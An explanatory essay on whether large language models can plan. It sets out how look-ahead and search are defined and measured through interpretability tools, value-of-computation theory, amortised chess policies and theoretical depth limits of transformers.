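# Can large language models plan? Look-ahead, alternative futures and the control of search

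## What planning means, and how a language model produces text

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a passage, it computes how likely each possible next token is. A token is a word or a piece of one. The surrounding program picks a token, appends it to the passage, and repeats the process. ChatGPT and Claude both run on models of this kind. Planning, an older topic in artificial intelligence, means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to one that meets a goal. Examples include finding a route for a delivery truck or an order in which to restack blocks. Since about 2023, researchers have argued over whether language models can plan.

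On the face of it, language models should not be able to plan. A bad early step can ruin a late one, so anyone planning a long job needs some view of step 200 when taking step 1, but a language model's procedure only deals with the next token. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) cites a sharper version of this objection from Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues (2024), who argued that a system that spends the same time on every token cannot be reasoning in any principled way on its own.

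Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026) nevertheless found, in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, that the best models they tested could write valid plans several hundred steps long. They gave several leading models freshly generated planning tasks, with one attempt at each and no outside tools, and checked the answers with VAL, a plan-checking program. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, wrote a valid 1,729-step plan for an elevator delivering passengers.

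Looking at what happens between one token and the next resolves part of the conflict. The rest is mostly about the word "planning", which has several meanings.

### How the text comes out

The model's input is a row of tokens. Common words usually take one token and rare ones several, and the vocabulary typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Each input token becomes a vector, a list of numbers, and a stack of layers transforms these vectors. One complete run from input to output is called a forward pass. The vector at one layer and one position is called a hidden state. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, recorded 62 such vectors of 5,376 numbers each at a single position of Gemma 4 31B, a Google model of moderate size.

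Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer does two jobs. Attention brings in information from other positions. A small network called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then reworks the result at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of research on the insides of neural networks, write the layer as a sum:

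$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the hidden state after that layer's attention and before its MLP. Because each layer adds to the hidden state, what an early layer adds can remain through the last layer.

Attention gives each available position a weight and adds in what those positions hold, in proportion to the weights. In a model that generates text, position 40 can draw on positions 1 to 40 but not on later ones. The model therefore has no access to its own future text, and anything in a hidden state about that text has to come from the input and from what the network learned in training. But whatever position 40 computes stays available to every later position, so an early hidden state can carry information that isn't needed to predict its own next token. Hidden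 states do hold much more than the next token. *What do your logits know?* (2026) lists examples from earlier work, including the grammatical structure of a sentence and the correct answer to a question that the model goes on to answer wrongly.

At the end of the pass, the last hidden state at the last position becomes a prediction. In the notation of *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026), the model multiplies that state by a matrix to get one score per vocabulary entry, $\phi = W_U h_L + b$. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

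$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\phi_y)}{\sum_v \exp(\phi_v)}$$

That is all a forward pass yields: one probability distribution over one token. The plan of 1,729 steps took thousands of them.

What the network computes depends on its weights, the adjustable strengths of its connections, which are set during training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the usual stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model an enormous quantity of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model gives more probability to the token that actually came next. Later, reinforcement learning rewards some outputs and penalises others. For mathematics and code, the reward can depend on whether the answer is correct. This makes the model more likely to produce early tokens that led to correct answers, even if they were unlikely continuations in ordinary text. "Trained to predict the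 next token" therefore accurately describes only the first stage, at least for models that write long plans. According to *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), pre-training already gives a model some ability to reason, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers amplifies it.

Models with this training usually write a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before they answer. The trace consists of ordinary tokens, and each one goes back into the input like any other. But it gives the model more forward passes before it has to commit to an answer, and a place to store intermediate results. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the Google models that Corrêa and colleagues tested, sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens on a single task. The objection about constant time per token is a serious one for a single forward pass, but it is much weaker when a model can run tens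 of thousands of passes and store intermediate results.

The safety report includes a riddle that shows the difference. It describes something that is dark as night in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that wrote no trace answered "sugar cube", while one that wrote a trace tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues, then settled on a coffee bean. The trace reads like a comparison of options, but it is harder to tell whether the comparison produced the answer, because a model can also write a justification for an answer it already has.

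### A planning task

A planning task consists of a set of states, a starting state $s_0$, a set of actions, a transition rule and a goal. The transition rule determines which actions are legal in each state and the state $T(s, a)$ that results from taking action $a$ in state $s$. A sequence of actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$ is a valid plan if each action $a_i$ is legal in state $s_{i-1}$, where $s_i = T(s_{i-1}, a_i)$, and the final state $s_n$ meets the goal.

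Corrêa and colleagues illustrate this with a truck and a package that are both in Paris. The package has to get to London. A state consists only of the locations of the two objects, and three actions are enough to deliver the package.

| Action | Truck afterwards | Package afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | Paris | Paris |
| load | Paris | in the truck |
| drive | London | in the truck |
| unload | London | London |

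Driving first would also be legal, but the truck would have to come back for the package, so the plan would take five actions instead of three. Both plans are valid, and Corrêa and colleagues accept either in their tests. Planning researchers call this satisficing, as opposed to optimal planning, which requires the shortest plan.

A validator applies the transition rule to each action in turn and checks the last state against the goal. It has no information about how the plan was produced, so a valid plan may have been written without looking ahead. For example, the following rule produces the three-action delivery plan using only the present state and the goal: if the package is waiting in Paris beside the truck, load it; if it is in the truck and the truck is in Paris, drive to London; if it is in the truck and the truck is in London, unload it. A learned rule of this kind is called an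 amortised policy. Training has already done the computation needed to find good moves, so applying the rule later requires no simulation of alternatives.

Long plans can come about in the same way. In Blocksworld, a classic puzzle about restacking blocks, Gemini's traces often show a well-known method of putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks. With several hundred blocks, this method gives a very long plan, but no step is harder than it would be with five. The length of a plan is therefore weak evidence of how far ahead the model looked.

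### Valid output, look-ahead and search

So "can language models plan?" runs together at least three questions.

One is whether the model outputs valid plans. A validator settles that, task by task.

Another question is whether the model, while writing an early token, already represents what it will write later. Suppose someone asks which animal has a trunk, and the model is going to answer "an elephant". It has to write "an" before "elephant". Maar and colleagues divide the planning that may happen here into two parts. Forward planning creates a representation of the later word at an earlier position, and backward planning uses that representation to shape the words in between, here the article. They call the planning implicit if the representation is in hidden states and explicit if it appears in the output. Look-ahead requires both forward and backward planning, because information about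 a later step has to affect the choice of an earlier one.

The remaining question is whether the model searches, meaning that it simulates more than one course of action some way forward and chooses by comparing the results. At least one of these courses will normally be a counterfactual option, which the model represents and assesses but may never take. On one view, only search counts as planning, because a real choice requires rejected options and some process for ranking them.

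The answers can differ. The truck rule above gives valid plans with no look-ahead. A poet who chooses a rhyme word and writes a line towards it is looking ahead, but may not have considered any other word. A route-finder with a faulty map may search thoroughly and still send the truck down a road that does not exist.

These cases cannot be distinguished by output alone. In Sion's example, an agent that turns left at a junction may have weighed both paths, repeated a stored response to a familiar scene, or followed a local rule. There are also intermediate cases, in which a system stores predictions of which states tend to follow which and uses them to choose quite flexibly, without simulating any particular future when it chooses. Language models can also solve the same task in different ways. Earlier work had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, chose its rhyme in advance on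 a poem task. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani and Watts, 2025) found that Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, solved the same task by improvising.

### Information that is present and information that is used

To get further than output, researchers open the model up. Four tools do most of the work.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen fact from a network's hidden states. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a translation network whose input may be English or French. Researchers feed one layer's hidden states to the probe and compare its guesses with the correct labels. If its errors fall during training, that layer carries information about the language.

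In activation patching, researchers take a hidden state from one run of the model and substitute it for the corresponding state in another run. The rest of the computation then proceeds as normal. If the output changes, the replaced state had an effect on it.

In ablation, researchers disable part of the network, for instance by setting its activity to zero or to an average value, and measure what the model can no longer do. A large drop in performance suggests that the model needed that part. A small drop is harder to interpret, because the same information may exist in several places and another part of the network may compensate.

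Steering adds a vector to a hidden state to shift the output in a particular way. A common method is to average the hidden states over examples with some property, subtract the average over examples without it, and add a multiple of the difference to the hidden state. If the output shifts consistently, that is evidence that the vector's direction causally influences it. However, Barez and colleagues warn that adding the vector may disturb several things at once, and that a direction found in one model or task may fail in another.

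A probe can show that information is present in a hidden state but not that the model uses it, and this distinction matters most when interpreting the results. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tested this by training some models on a control dataset in which a linguistic property did not help with the task. Probes recovered the property from those models about as well as from models with ordinary training. Low accuracy does not show that information is absent either, because a probe can be too simple to find it. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that researchers have often inferred absence from low accuracy.

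It is easy to mistake information about a later step for evidence of planning. Suppose a probe on the delivery task looks at the hidden state just as the model writes "load" and correctly predicts that "drive" will follow. In this task driving always follows loading, so any information that identifies the current step also predicts the next one, and the model may have chosen "load" without using any information about "drive". *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) raises the same concern about stories: when a probe can read future events from hidden states, the model may be anticipating them, or it may only hold information that helps with the current prediction.

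To show that a model uses a representation, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) gives a simple example. Claude answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is located, and the researchers found a representation of Texas in its intermediate steps. When they replaced it with a representation of California, the answer became "Sacramento", which showed that the model was using the intermediate step. A comparable test of look-ahead would change the represented later word and check whether the earlier words change to fit it, such as whether "an" becomes "a" when "elephant" is replaced with "horse". A positive result would not show that the model searches, because a model can be guided by one represented future without comparing it with others.

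## The argument that planning needs alternatives and a loop that chooses among them

The view that only search counts as planning rests on an argument about what it takes to make a choice. It has three premises.

1. To choose an action for its consequences, a system needs some way to work out those consequences beforehand. Researchers usually call this a world model, though it may be no more than the transition rule of a puzzle.
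2. To choose is to compare, and a comparison needs at least one action that the system will not take. So the system has to work out the consequences of something that never happens.
3. Something has to hold the options, score each one by how well it serves a goal, and select one. The goal has to sit above the next token, since a likely next word may still be a bad move.

A process that holds, scores and selects options in this way is a meta-loop. If the argument is sound, a system without one may act sensibly and even write valid plans, but it isn't planning.

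Choosing each token already involves comparing many thousands of alternatives, since the language model scores its whole vocabulary and the surrounding program picks an entry. This may not be the kind of choice that planning needs, because the alternatives are single tokens and each score is a probability that comes straight out of the forward pass. After reinforcement learning, a high score can partly reflect how useful a token is. Even then, the scoring step does not have to work out what would follow from each token, because training may have built the answer in, as with a learned truck rule.

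A popular version of the argument from 2024 adds a claim about architecture. Newport's *ChatGPT Can't Plan. This Matters* starts with some failures of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Microsoft researchers had shown it the equation 7×4 + 8×8 = 92 and asked it to change one number on the left so that the total became 106, which it failed to do. It also failed to write a sensible poem whose last line was the first line reversed. Newport argued that such tasks require simulating the future, and that language models of any size will never do this because their networks are feed-forward and cannot iterate. A reader replied under the article that only the generation of a single token is feed-forward, and that the model does loop because each token goes back into the input.

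The reader was right about that, and models have since written valid plans of more than a thousand steps. The architectural claim is therefore a poor reason to deny that language models plan, but the three premises don't depend on it. A model could compare alternatives through the loop that feeds its tokens back in, but having the loop doesn't show that it does.

### The loop, with numbers

In its textbook form, the loop proposes some actions, simulates where each would lead, and evaluates the states it reaches. It then backs up those values, meaning that it passes the worth of later states back to the choice that leads to them. Finally it chooses the action with the best total. One equation covers the backing up and the choosing:

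$$V(s) = \max_a \,[\, r(s,a) + V(s') \,], \qquad s' = T(s,a)$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the immediate payoff of action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s')$ is the most the system can collect from the next state onwards. $V$ is zero when nothing is left to do. Because $V$ appears on both sides of the equation, the computation has to run forward to the end of the task and then work back.

The package delivery from Paris to London fits this if every action has a payoff of −1. The best plan that starts with loading then totals −3, and the best plan that starts with driving totals −5, so loading is the first action with the highest total.

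The following example shows the benefit of look-ahead. Suppose a courier can accept one of two jobs. Job A pays 5 now and 1 later. Job B pays 2 now, and leads to a second job worth 9 only if a mountain road is open.

| | Now | Later, road open | Later, road closed | Total, open | Total, closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 5 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Job B | 2 | 9 | 0 | 11 | 2 |

A greedy rule compares only immediate payoffs, so it picks A because 5 is more than 2. If the road is open, look-ahead picks B because its total is 11, against 6 for A. This works only if the later 9 counts towards the first choice, which requires value backup. Without it, a courier might know that a job worth 9 lies over the mountain and still take A, because they never add the 9 to B's payoff.

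The loop also depends on the quality of its parts. A courier who wrongly believes that the road is open will look ahead, choose B and end up with 2, when the greedy rule would have earned 6. Examining more options doesn't help either if the scoring is poor. *Tiresias* (2026) describes a planner that proposes routes, uses a world model to imagine each outcome, and ranks the results. Its success rate levelled off at around 128 candidates, although the best candidate in the pool kept getting better, because the planner didn't pick the better routes it had available.

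Language models may be better at some of these steps than others. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested open models of up to 27 billion parameters. They found that larger models with written reasoning were better at judging whether an action is legal and what it immediately leads to, but hardly better at judging which states can be reached at all.

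### Deciding what to examine, and when to stop

A planner can rarely simulate every possible future. Three options at each of ten steps give 59,049 lines of action. In chess, with roughly 30 legal moves in a position, looking four moves ahead gives about 810,000. A planner must therefore also decide which futures to simulate and when to stop and act. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, call this the metalevel problem and distinguish it from the object-level problem of which action to take in the world. A system that handles both has meta-level control, the stronger form of the meta-loop.

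The idea that this second decision has a right answer goes back to the 1960s. Ronald Howard had worked out how much a piece of information is worth to someone making a decision. In 1968, James Matheson applied the same reasoning to computations, and I. J. Good independently proposed using it to control search in chess. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, turned it into a working program by treating each search step as a decision, just as an action in the world is. The value of a step then depends on how much it is likely to improve the final choice.

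Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, gives a modern statement. Let $m_a$ be the expected payoff of action $a$ given what the system knows now, and $m_a'$ the same quantity once it has seen the result of computation $c$. If the system is going to act straight afterwards, the value of the computation is

$$\mathrm{VOC}(c) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_a m_a'\big] - \max_a m_a$$

from which one subtracts the cost of computing.

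Now suppose the courier doesn't know whether the road is open and gives it an even chance. Job B is worth 2 + ½ × 9 = 6.5 on average, and A is still worth 6, so without further thought the courier takes B. But the courier could check first, by telephoning or by working through the weather reports, then take B for 11 if the road is open and A for 6 if it is closed. That averages 8.5, so the check is worth 8.5 − 6.5 = 2. If checking costs 1, the courier is left with 7.5 on average, which beats 6.5. If it costs 3, the courier is left with 5.5 and does better to take B without checking.

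The value of checking depends on how close the decision is. If the road is open with probability $p$, B is worth $2 + 9p$, which is more than A when $p$ is above 4/9. Below that point the check is worth $5p$, and above it $4(1-p)$. If checking reduces the payoff by 1, it is worthwhile only when $p$ lies between 0.2 and 0.75, so a courier who is nearly certain either way should go without checking.

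The check is also worth making only if it could change the decision. If the second job paid 3 instead of 9, B would come to 5 at best and A would still come to 6, so nothing learned about the road could change the choice. The check would resolve as much uncertainty as before but have no value. Tuisov proves a general result: a system that always picks the most informative computation can end up with an arbitrarily small fraction of the available value. *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013) uses the same idea to discard parts of a game tree where no change in a position's value could alter which move currently looks best.

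Russell's program for the board game Othello repeatedly performs the computation whose value most exceeds the effort it takes, and moves when no computation is worth the effort. Its opponent used alpha-beta search, the standard method, which explores to a fixed depth, here six moves, and skips branches that cannot affect the result. Both used the same function to judge positions. Russell's program won six games to two and examined 76,371 positions, while its opponent examined 4.6 million. Eight games is a small sample for comparing playing strength, but the sixtyfold difference in positions examined is hard to attribute to chance.

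One difficulty with the method is that the formula values each computation as if it were the last. Hay and colleagues point out that a system relying on this tends to stop too early, because it often takes more than one computation to change the choice. Suppose the mountain road has two tunnels, each open with probability 0.4, and the courier needs both. B is initially worth 2 + 9 × 0.16 = 3.44. If the courier learns that one tunnel is open, B rises to 5.6, which is still less than A's 6. A single check therefore can't change the choice, so the formula gives it a value of zero. But checking the other tunnel whenever the first is open gives a 16% chance of switching to B and gaining 5, which is worth 0.8. If each check takes 0.2 off the payoff, the expected deduction is only 0.28.

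The other difficulty is that deciding what to compute also takes computation. Tuisov writes down equations for the ideal policy, including when to stop, and notes that solving them is generally as hard as the original search problem. Practical systems therefore use approximations, and some control only part of the process. UCT, a method behind several strong Go programs, has a rule for choosing the next line to simulate, but Hay and colleagues observe that the theory it borrows doesn't cover when to stop. An outside limit on time or on the number of simulations has to end the search.

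### LeCun's proposal for separate parts

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed an architecture based on similar considerations in the position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), which asks how machines could learn to reason and plan over several time horizons. Slides from a talk by LeCun (2022) describe the parts. A perception module estimates the state of the world, and a world model predicts future states. A cost module computes what LeCun calls "discomfort". The actor looks for the sequence of actions with the best outcome, and a short-term memory stores states together with their costs. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* also describes a configurator, which provides executive control by setting up the other modules for a given task.

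Almost every step of the loop has its own module here. The configurator comes closest to meta-level control, but it sets up the world model for a task, which is not quite the same as deciding when to stop using it.

LeCun assumes that every module is differentiable, so the system can calculate how a small change in a module's input would affect the cost. The actor can then start from a single proposed sequence of actions and keep adjusting it to lower the predicted cost. The system still represents and assesses sequences that it never carries out, but it compares each plan with a slightly altered version, one after another, and never has a list of options. The word "holding" in the premise about alternatives should therefore not be read as holding them all at once.

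LeCun contrasted this design with language models. In slides, LeCun (2024) described them as fluent but with only limited world models, planning and reasoning, and listed planning among the things they were not good for. As a claim about the models' output, this now looks wrong. LeCun's position on architecture has changed much less. In slides from April 2026, LeCun (2026) still has the system produce its actions by search or optimisation, with a world model predicting the consequences of imagined actions.

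The argument gives some support to the view that a planner must simulate, evaluate and select, but much less to the view that it needs separate modules to do so. The three premises don't rule out one network doing all of these jobs with overlapping parts, or doing them in writing.

### Acting well without simulating

The premise about consequences is open to attack from another side. An amortised policy, like the truck rule, may choose well without simulating anything.

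The researcher beren, in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, draws the relevant distinction. A direct optimiser meets a situation and computes a good response on the spot, for instance by building a tree of possible moves. An amortised optimiser learns from a large collection of situations and good responses, and afterwards maps new situations straight to responses. In terms of actions, the direct optimiser solves

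$$a^* = \arg\max_a U(s,a)$$

afresh for each state $s$, where $U$ measures how good the outcome is. The amortised optimiser solves a different problem once, during training:

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a^*)\sim D}\big[L(a^*, f_\phi(s))\big]$$

Training adjusts the settings $\phi$ so that the network $f_\phi$ reproduces the good actions in the dataset $D$ with as little error $L$ as possible. After training, each decision takes only one forward pass. The word "amortised" comes from accounting, where it means spreading a large initial expense over many uses.

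A comment under beren's post gives an example from language models. A developer with a reward model, a network that scores answers, can use direct optimisation by having the language model write many answers and keeping the highest-scoring one. The developer can instead use the scores in reinforcement learning, so that the language model tends to write a high-scoring answer at the first attempt. The two methods might produce much the same text.

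Chess provides the best-known test of how far amortisation can go. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that relies on search, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position from ten million human games. They then trained transformers to predict the resulting 15.3 billion or so values. Their largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It got the entire sequence of moves right in 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, compared with 95.6% for AlphaZero running 400 simulations per move. Memorisation can't explain the puzzle score, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data.

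This result challenges the view that strong chess requires simulating moves when choosing them, but it is less clear-cut than it looks, for several reasons.

The program around the network does compare options, by running the network once for each legal move and playing the move with the highest predicted value. But it doesn't simulate what would happen after any of those moves. Ruoss and colleagues also trained networks to name the best move without predicting values. In a comparison of small models, these networks solved 65.7% of puzzles, while those that predict each move's value solved 83.3%. Most of the gap seems to come from the move-naming networks having less training data.

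The search also took place earlier, when Stockfish produced the training values, using the equivalent of about 8,864 days of running time. A defender of the argument can say that Stockfish examined the alternatives and the network learned from the results. This seems right as an account of the network's training, but it concedes that the network can now act well without repeating the search.

The policy also had trouble finishing games. The training data gave every forced win Stockfish found a 100% chance of winning, whether it took three moves or five. Because several winning moves could tie and the program had no record of its past moves, it sometimes switched from one winning line to another and failed to win. Ruoss and colleagues addressed this by letting Stockfish choose when the top five moves all scored above 99%, so the rating of 2895 depends a little on Stockfish's search. Against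 other programs, the rating was 2299. The network did not fully match Stockfish, and "without search" means only that the program around the network does not search. Researchers would need to examine the internal computations of such a network to establish whether it looks ahead.

An amortised policy is not guaranteed to work well in unfamiliar situations. As beren puts it, a tree-search program needs only the rules of chess and a lot of computing time, while an amortised player has to see millions of games and depends on how well it generalises from them. In practice, systems combine the two approaches. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, used learned judgements to decide which lines of play to search and to estimate their value without playing them out.

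The premise about consequences is too strong as a claim about good behaviour, because a system may choose well without using a world model when new situations resemble old ones. The premise is more plausible as a claim about what planning is, but then it leaves open how often a capable system needs to plan.

### Working backward from the goal

Some planning seems to involve no alternatives. For example, if a truck has to take a package from Paris to London, the last action must be to unload it in London. The truck must therefore arrive with the package on board, so somebody must first load it in Paris. The planner works out each step from the one after it. This is look-ahead, because information about the end of the plan determines its beginning, but the planner never considers an option and rejects it.

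Newport's arithmetic puzzle can be solved the same way. People could just as well subtract as simulate the effect of a larger number of sevens, which is how Newport holds they solve it. The 8×8 contributes 64, so the other product has to be 106 − 64 = 42, which is 7×6, and the 4 becomes a 6 without anyone having to try a 5 first.

But this assumes that the 4 is the number to change. Changing the 7 would require 42 ÷ 4 = 10.5, and changing one of the 8s would require 78 ÷ 8 = 9.75. Someone who insists on whole numbers has to rule these out, either by trying them or by seeing at a glance that they won't work. Working backward removes the search over values but leaves a small choice of which number to change. The delivery also involves a choice if there is a train as well as a truck. The reversible poem is harder still. Its constraint ties the first line to the last but doesn't show how to write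 a line that reads well in both directions, so a poet would probably have to try several.

The premise that planning needs alternatives therefore holds when there is more than one way to reach the goal, but when there is only one, a system can plan by deduction. This matters for rhyming, which is often used to test planning in language models, because a model may select one rhyme word and write towards it without considering any others.

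### An optimiser inside the trained network

A learned network might itself search, if searching was the best way to do well in training, so the distinction drawn so far between a learned policy and search may not always hold.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) define an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. The definition depends on how the system works inside. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Similarly, a training algorithm searches through possible networks, and the network it finds is usually a set of tuned heuristics. If that network is itself an optimiser, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimiser,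 from a Greek word they use as the opposite of "meta".

They expect the nature of the task to make a difference. Simple rules suffice for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, so training has no reason to produce a search. Chess has too many positions for a separate rule about each, and a general method of searching takes less space to store than the moves it would find. They sketch the trade-off in a toy model. Suppose training has a total effort $P$ to spend on a task with $N$ different situations, each of which needs its own policy. Training can tune responses in advance, which spreads the effort over all $N$ situations. Or it can pay a price $f(x)$ to build a network that supplies effort $x$ by itself in whatever situation it meets. Training does best by choosing

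$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right]$$

If $f(x) = x^2$, for instance, the best amount of optimisation to build into the network is $x = N/2$, as long as $P$ is large enough to cover $f(x)$. Ten times as many situations then call for ten times as much optimisation inside the network. The model rests on questionable simplifications, and Hubinger and colleagues don't claim much for it, but it does suggest why varied tasks might favour search when the network is used.

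But training tends to improve a network in small steps, which may work against search because half a search algorithm may be useless. A limit on running time also favours ready-made heuristics over search. An ability to save and recall intermediate results favours search, because it gives the computation more room.

Language models fall between these cases. Within one forward pass, the fixed number of layers limits how many search steps can run in sequence. For this reason, beren thought a powerful optimiser would be hard, though not impossible, to build inside a single pass. One reader of the post thought even that too confident, and doubted that anyone knows what architecture a direct optimiser needs. Across many passes the limit mostly goes away, because earlier tokens can store results for later ones. beren's post treats search within one pass and search across many as separate possibilities.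 Evidence for the first has to come from hidden states, while the second calls for evidence from the text as well.

Learned optimisation doesn't refute the three premises, but it rules out the easiest way of using them, which is to conclude that a model lacks a meta-loop because its designers didn't build one or because it was trained only to predict the next token. Good play doesn't establish that a model has a meta-loop either, as the chess networks show. Hubinger and colleagues themselves warned that it would be hard to tell whether a given model is an optimiser, partly because there was no precise general definition.

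### Five signs

A more workable approach is to break the argument's demands into separate findings, each of which a model could show without the next.

1. **Information about a later step is present at an earlier one.** Something in the courier's head, or in a network's hidden state, concerns the mountain road before the courier has accepted a job.
2. **That information shapes the earlier step.** If news of the road changes, so may the job that the courier accepts.
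3. **The system represents several alternatives.** These have to be courses of action with some extent in time. A list of probable next tokens doesn't qualify.
4. **The choice follows a comparison of the alternatives by value.** As the chance of an open road rises, the courier should switch from A to B when it passes 4/9. How familiar each job sounds should make no difference.
5. **The process controls what it examines and for how long.** The courier looks into the road when the decision is close, and doesn't bother when the second job pays only 3.

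Nainani and Watts define planning in a language model by two criteria: the model encodes a future token in advance, and that encoding affects the tokens leading up to it. These criteria correspond closely to presence and influence, and together they amount to look-ahead. In some cases, Nainani and Watts also found that Gemma-2-2B chose the wrong one of several competing plans, which suggests that it represented alternatives. This finding does not show how the model chose. It may have compared the plans by value and misjudged them, or it may have followed the plan with the strongest association without comparing their value.

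Deduction from a goal can show only presence and influence. A tree search with a fixed number of simulations compares alternatives by value, but it doesn't decide when to stop because that number is set in advance. Behaviour alone won't settle the harder cases, since training could in principle teach a network to switch jobs at 4/9, or to ask about the road only when the answer matters, without comparing alternatives.

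## What one-token-at-a-time training can teach: theory and small trained models

Whether a language model can look ahead, let alone search, depends partly on how much computation it can do between one token and the next, and on whether training leads it to use that computation for anything beyond the next token. In theory, a single forward pass can do a surprising amount of look-ahead, but models learn to do much less.

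### Layers as serial steps

A transformer's layers run in order, so the number of layers limits how many steps a forward pass can do in sequence. Widening the network lets it do more in parallel at each step but doesn't add steps. Writing a token does add steps, because the token is fed back into the first layer. A 60-layer model runs 60 layers in sequence if it answers immediately, and about 60,000 if it writes a thousand tokens first. However, only the token itself returns to the first layer, and a token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, so a longer intermediate result takes several tokens.

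*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) lists the main theoretical limits. A transformer of fixed depth can only solve problems in the complexity class TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit with a fixed number of stages can solve however long the input is. If the depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length, a transformer can also solve graph connectivity, which means deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network such as a road map. A transformer can compute still more if it writes out its reasoning.

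Logarithmic depth is enough because a layer can do better than add one step. Suppose a layer starts with a record of everything within four steps of each point. By joining pairs of these records end to end, it can finish with everything within eight. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, prove that a transformer with $k$ layers, for $k \geq 3$, can look ahead

$$1 + 2^{k-3}$$

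steps in a graph, which is 9 steps for six layers and 129 for ten. They also prove that two layers are enough for depth-first search, which follows one route until it fails and then backs up, provided the model writes down every move.

### How far models get without writing

A model with dozens of layers ought to be able to look very far ahead on these figures. Measured performance is nowhere near that.

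Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models from scratch, with up to 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights), mostly on a trillion tokens of text. One test stated the birth years of three people, linked three more people to them with sentences like "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", and asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. Answering takes two lookups, and guessing among the three years scores 33.3%. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, but most of their advantage over guessing vanished when 500 tokens of unrelated text came between the statements. All the other models scored close to the guessing rate. The same models scored at least 99.1% when the text stated the year directly, so the extra lookup was the problem. The models had only been pre-trained and were much smaller than the leading ones.

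Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, tested larger models on star-shaped graphs, in which several arms of equal length run out from a centre. The prompt lists the links and names the end of one arm, and the model must immediately name the first point on that arm. Longer arms need more steps of look-ahead.

| Model | Preparation | Longest arm above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters | trained from scratch | 3 |
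| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | fine-tuned on the task | 3 |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion | fine-tuned on the task | 5 |
| GPT-4o | fine-tuned on the task | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning turned off | examples in the prompt | 7 |

The standard for passing in this table is low: a model needs to do detectably better than guessing for only one of the numbers of arms tested. Graph size doesn't explain the failures, because models that failed on a star with two arms of six points each, or 13 points in total, had no trouble with larger stars whose arms were shorter. When Xu and colleagues instead trained models to write the route backwards from the goal, the models solved stars with arms of twenty points after just 20 training updates.

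So GPT-4o looks only two steps further ahead than a tiny network, although the theoretical limit is far higher. The theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Allen-Zhu argues that whether such weights can be learned matters far more than whether they exist.

### How next-token training can reward preparation

Next-token training looks as if it should make a model short-sighted, because each position is responsible only for predicting the token that follows it. But later positions read the hidden states of earlier ones. If something stored at position 10 helps to predict the token after position 30, training strengthens whatever stored it. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write this as

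$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j$$

Here $\ell_j$ is the loss at position $j$, which measures how wrong the prediction was, and $\theta_i$ is the model's weights as used at position $i$, although the weights are the same at every position. The gradient $\nabla$ describes how the loss changes when the weights change slightly. Terms with $j = i$ improve the prediction at position $i$, while terms with $j > i$ improve a later prediction by changing what the model computes at position $i$.

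The later losses can teach the model to store useful information, but they don't reward it for choosing a word because of where that word leads. In pre-training the text is fixed, so the same words follow position 10 whichever word the model rates most likely there. Reinforcement learning can reward such choices because the model has to continue from its own words.

When a hidden state contains information useful for later tokens, the model may not have computed it for that purpose. Wu and colleagues distinguish two explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes features that help only with later tokens, possibly making its current prediction worse. In the breadcrumbs account, the features that best predict the next token also happen to be useful later. For instance, working out that the subject of a sentence is plural helps predict both the next word and a verb ten words later.

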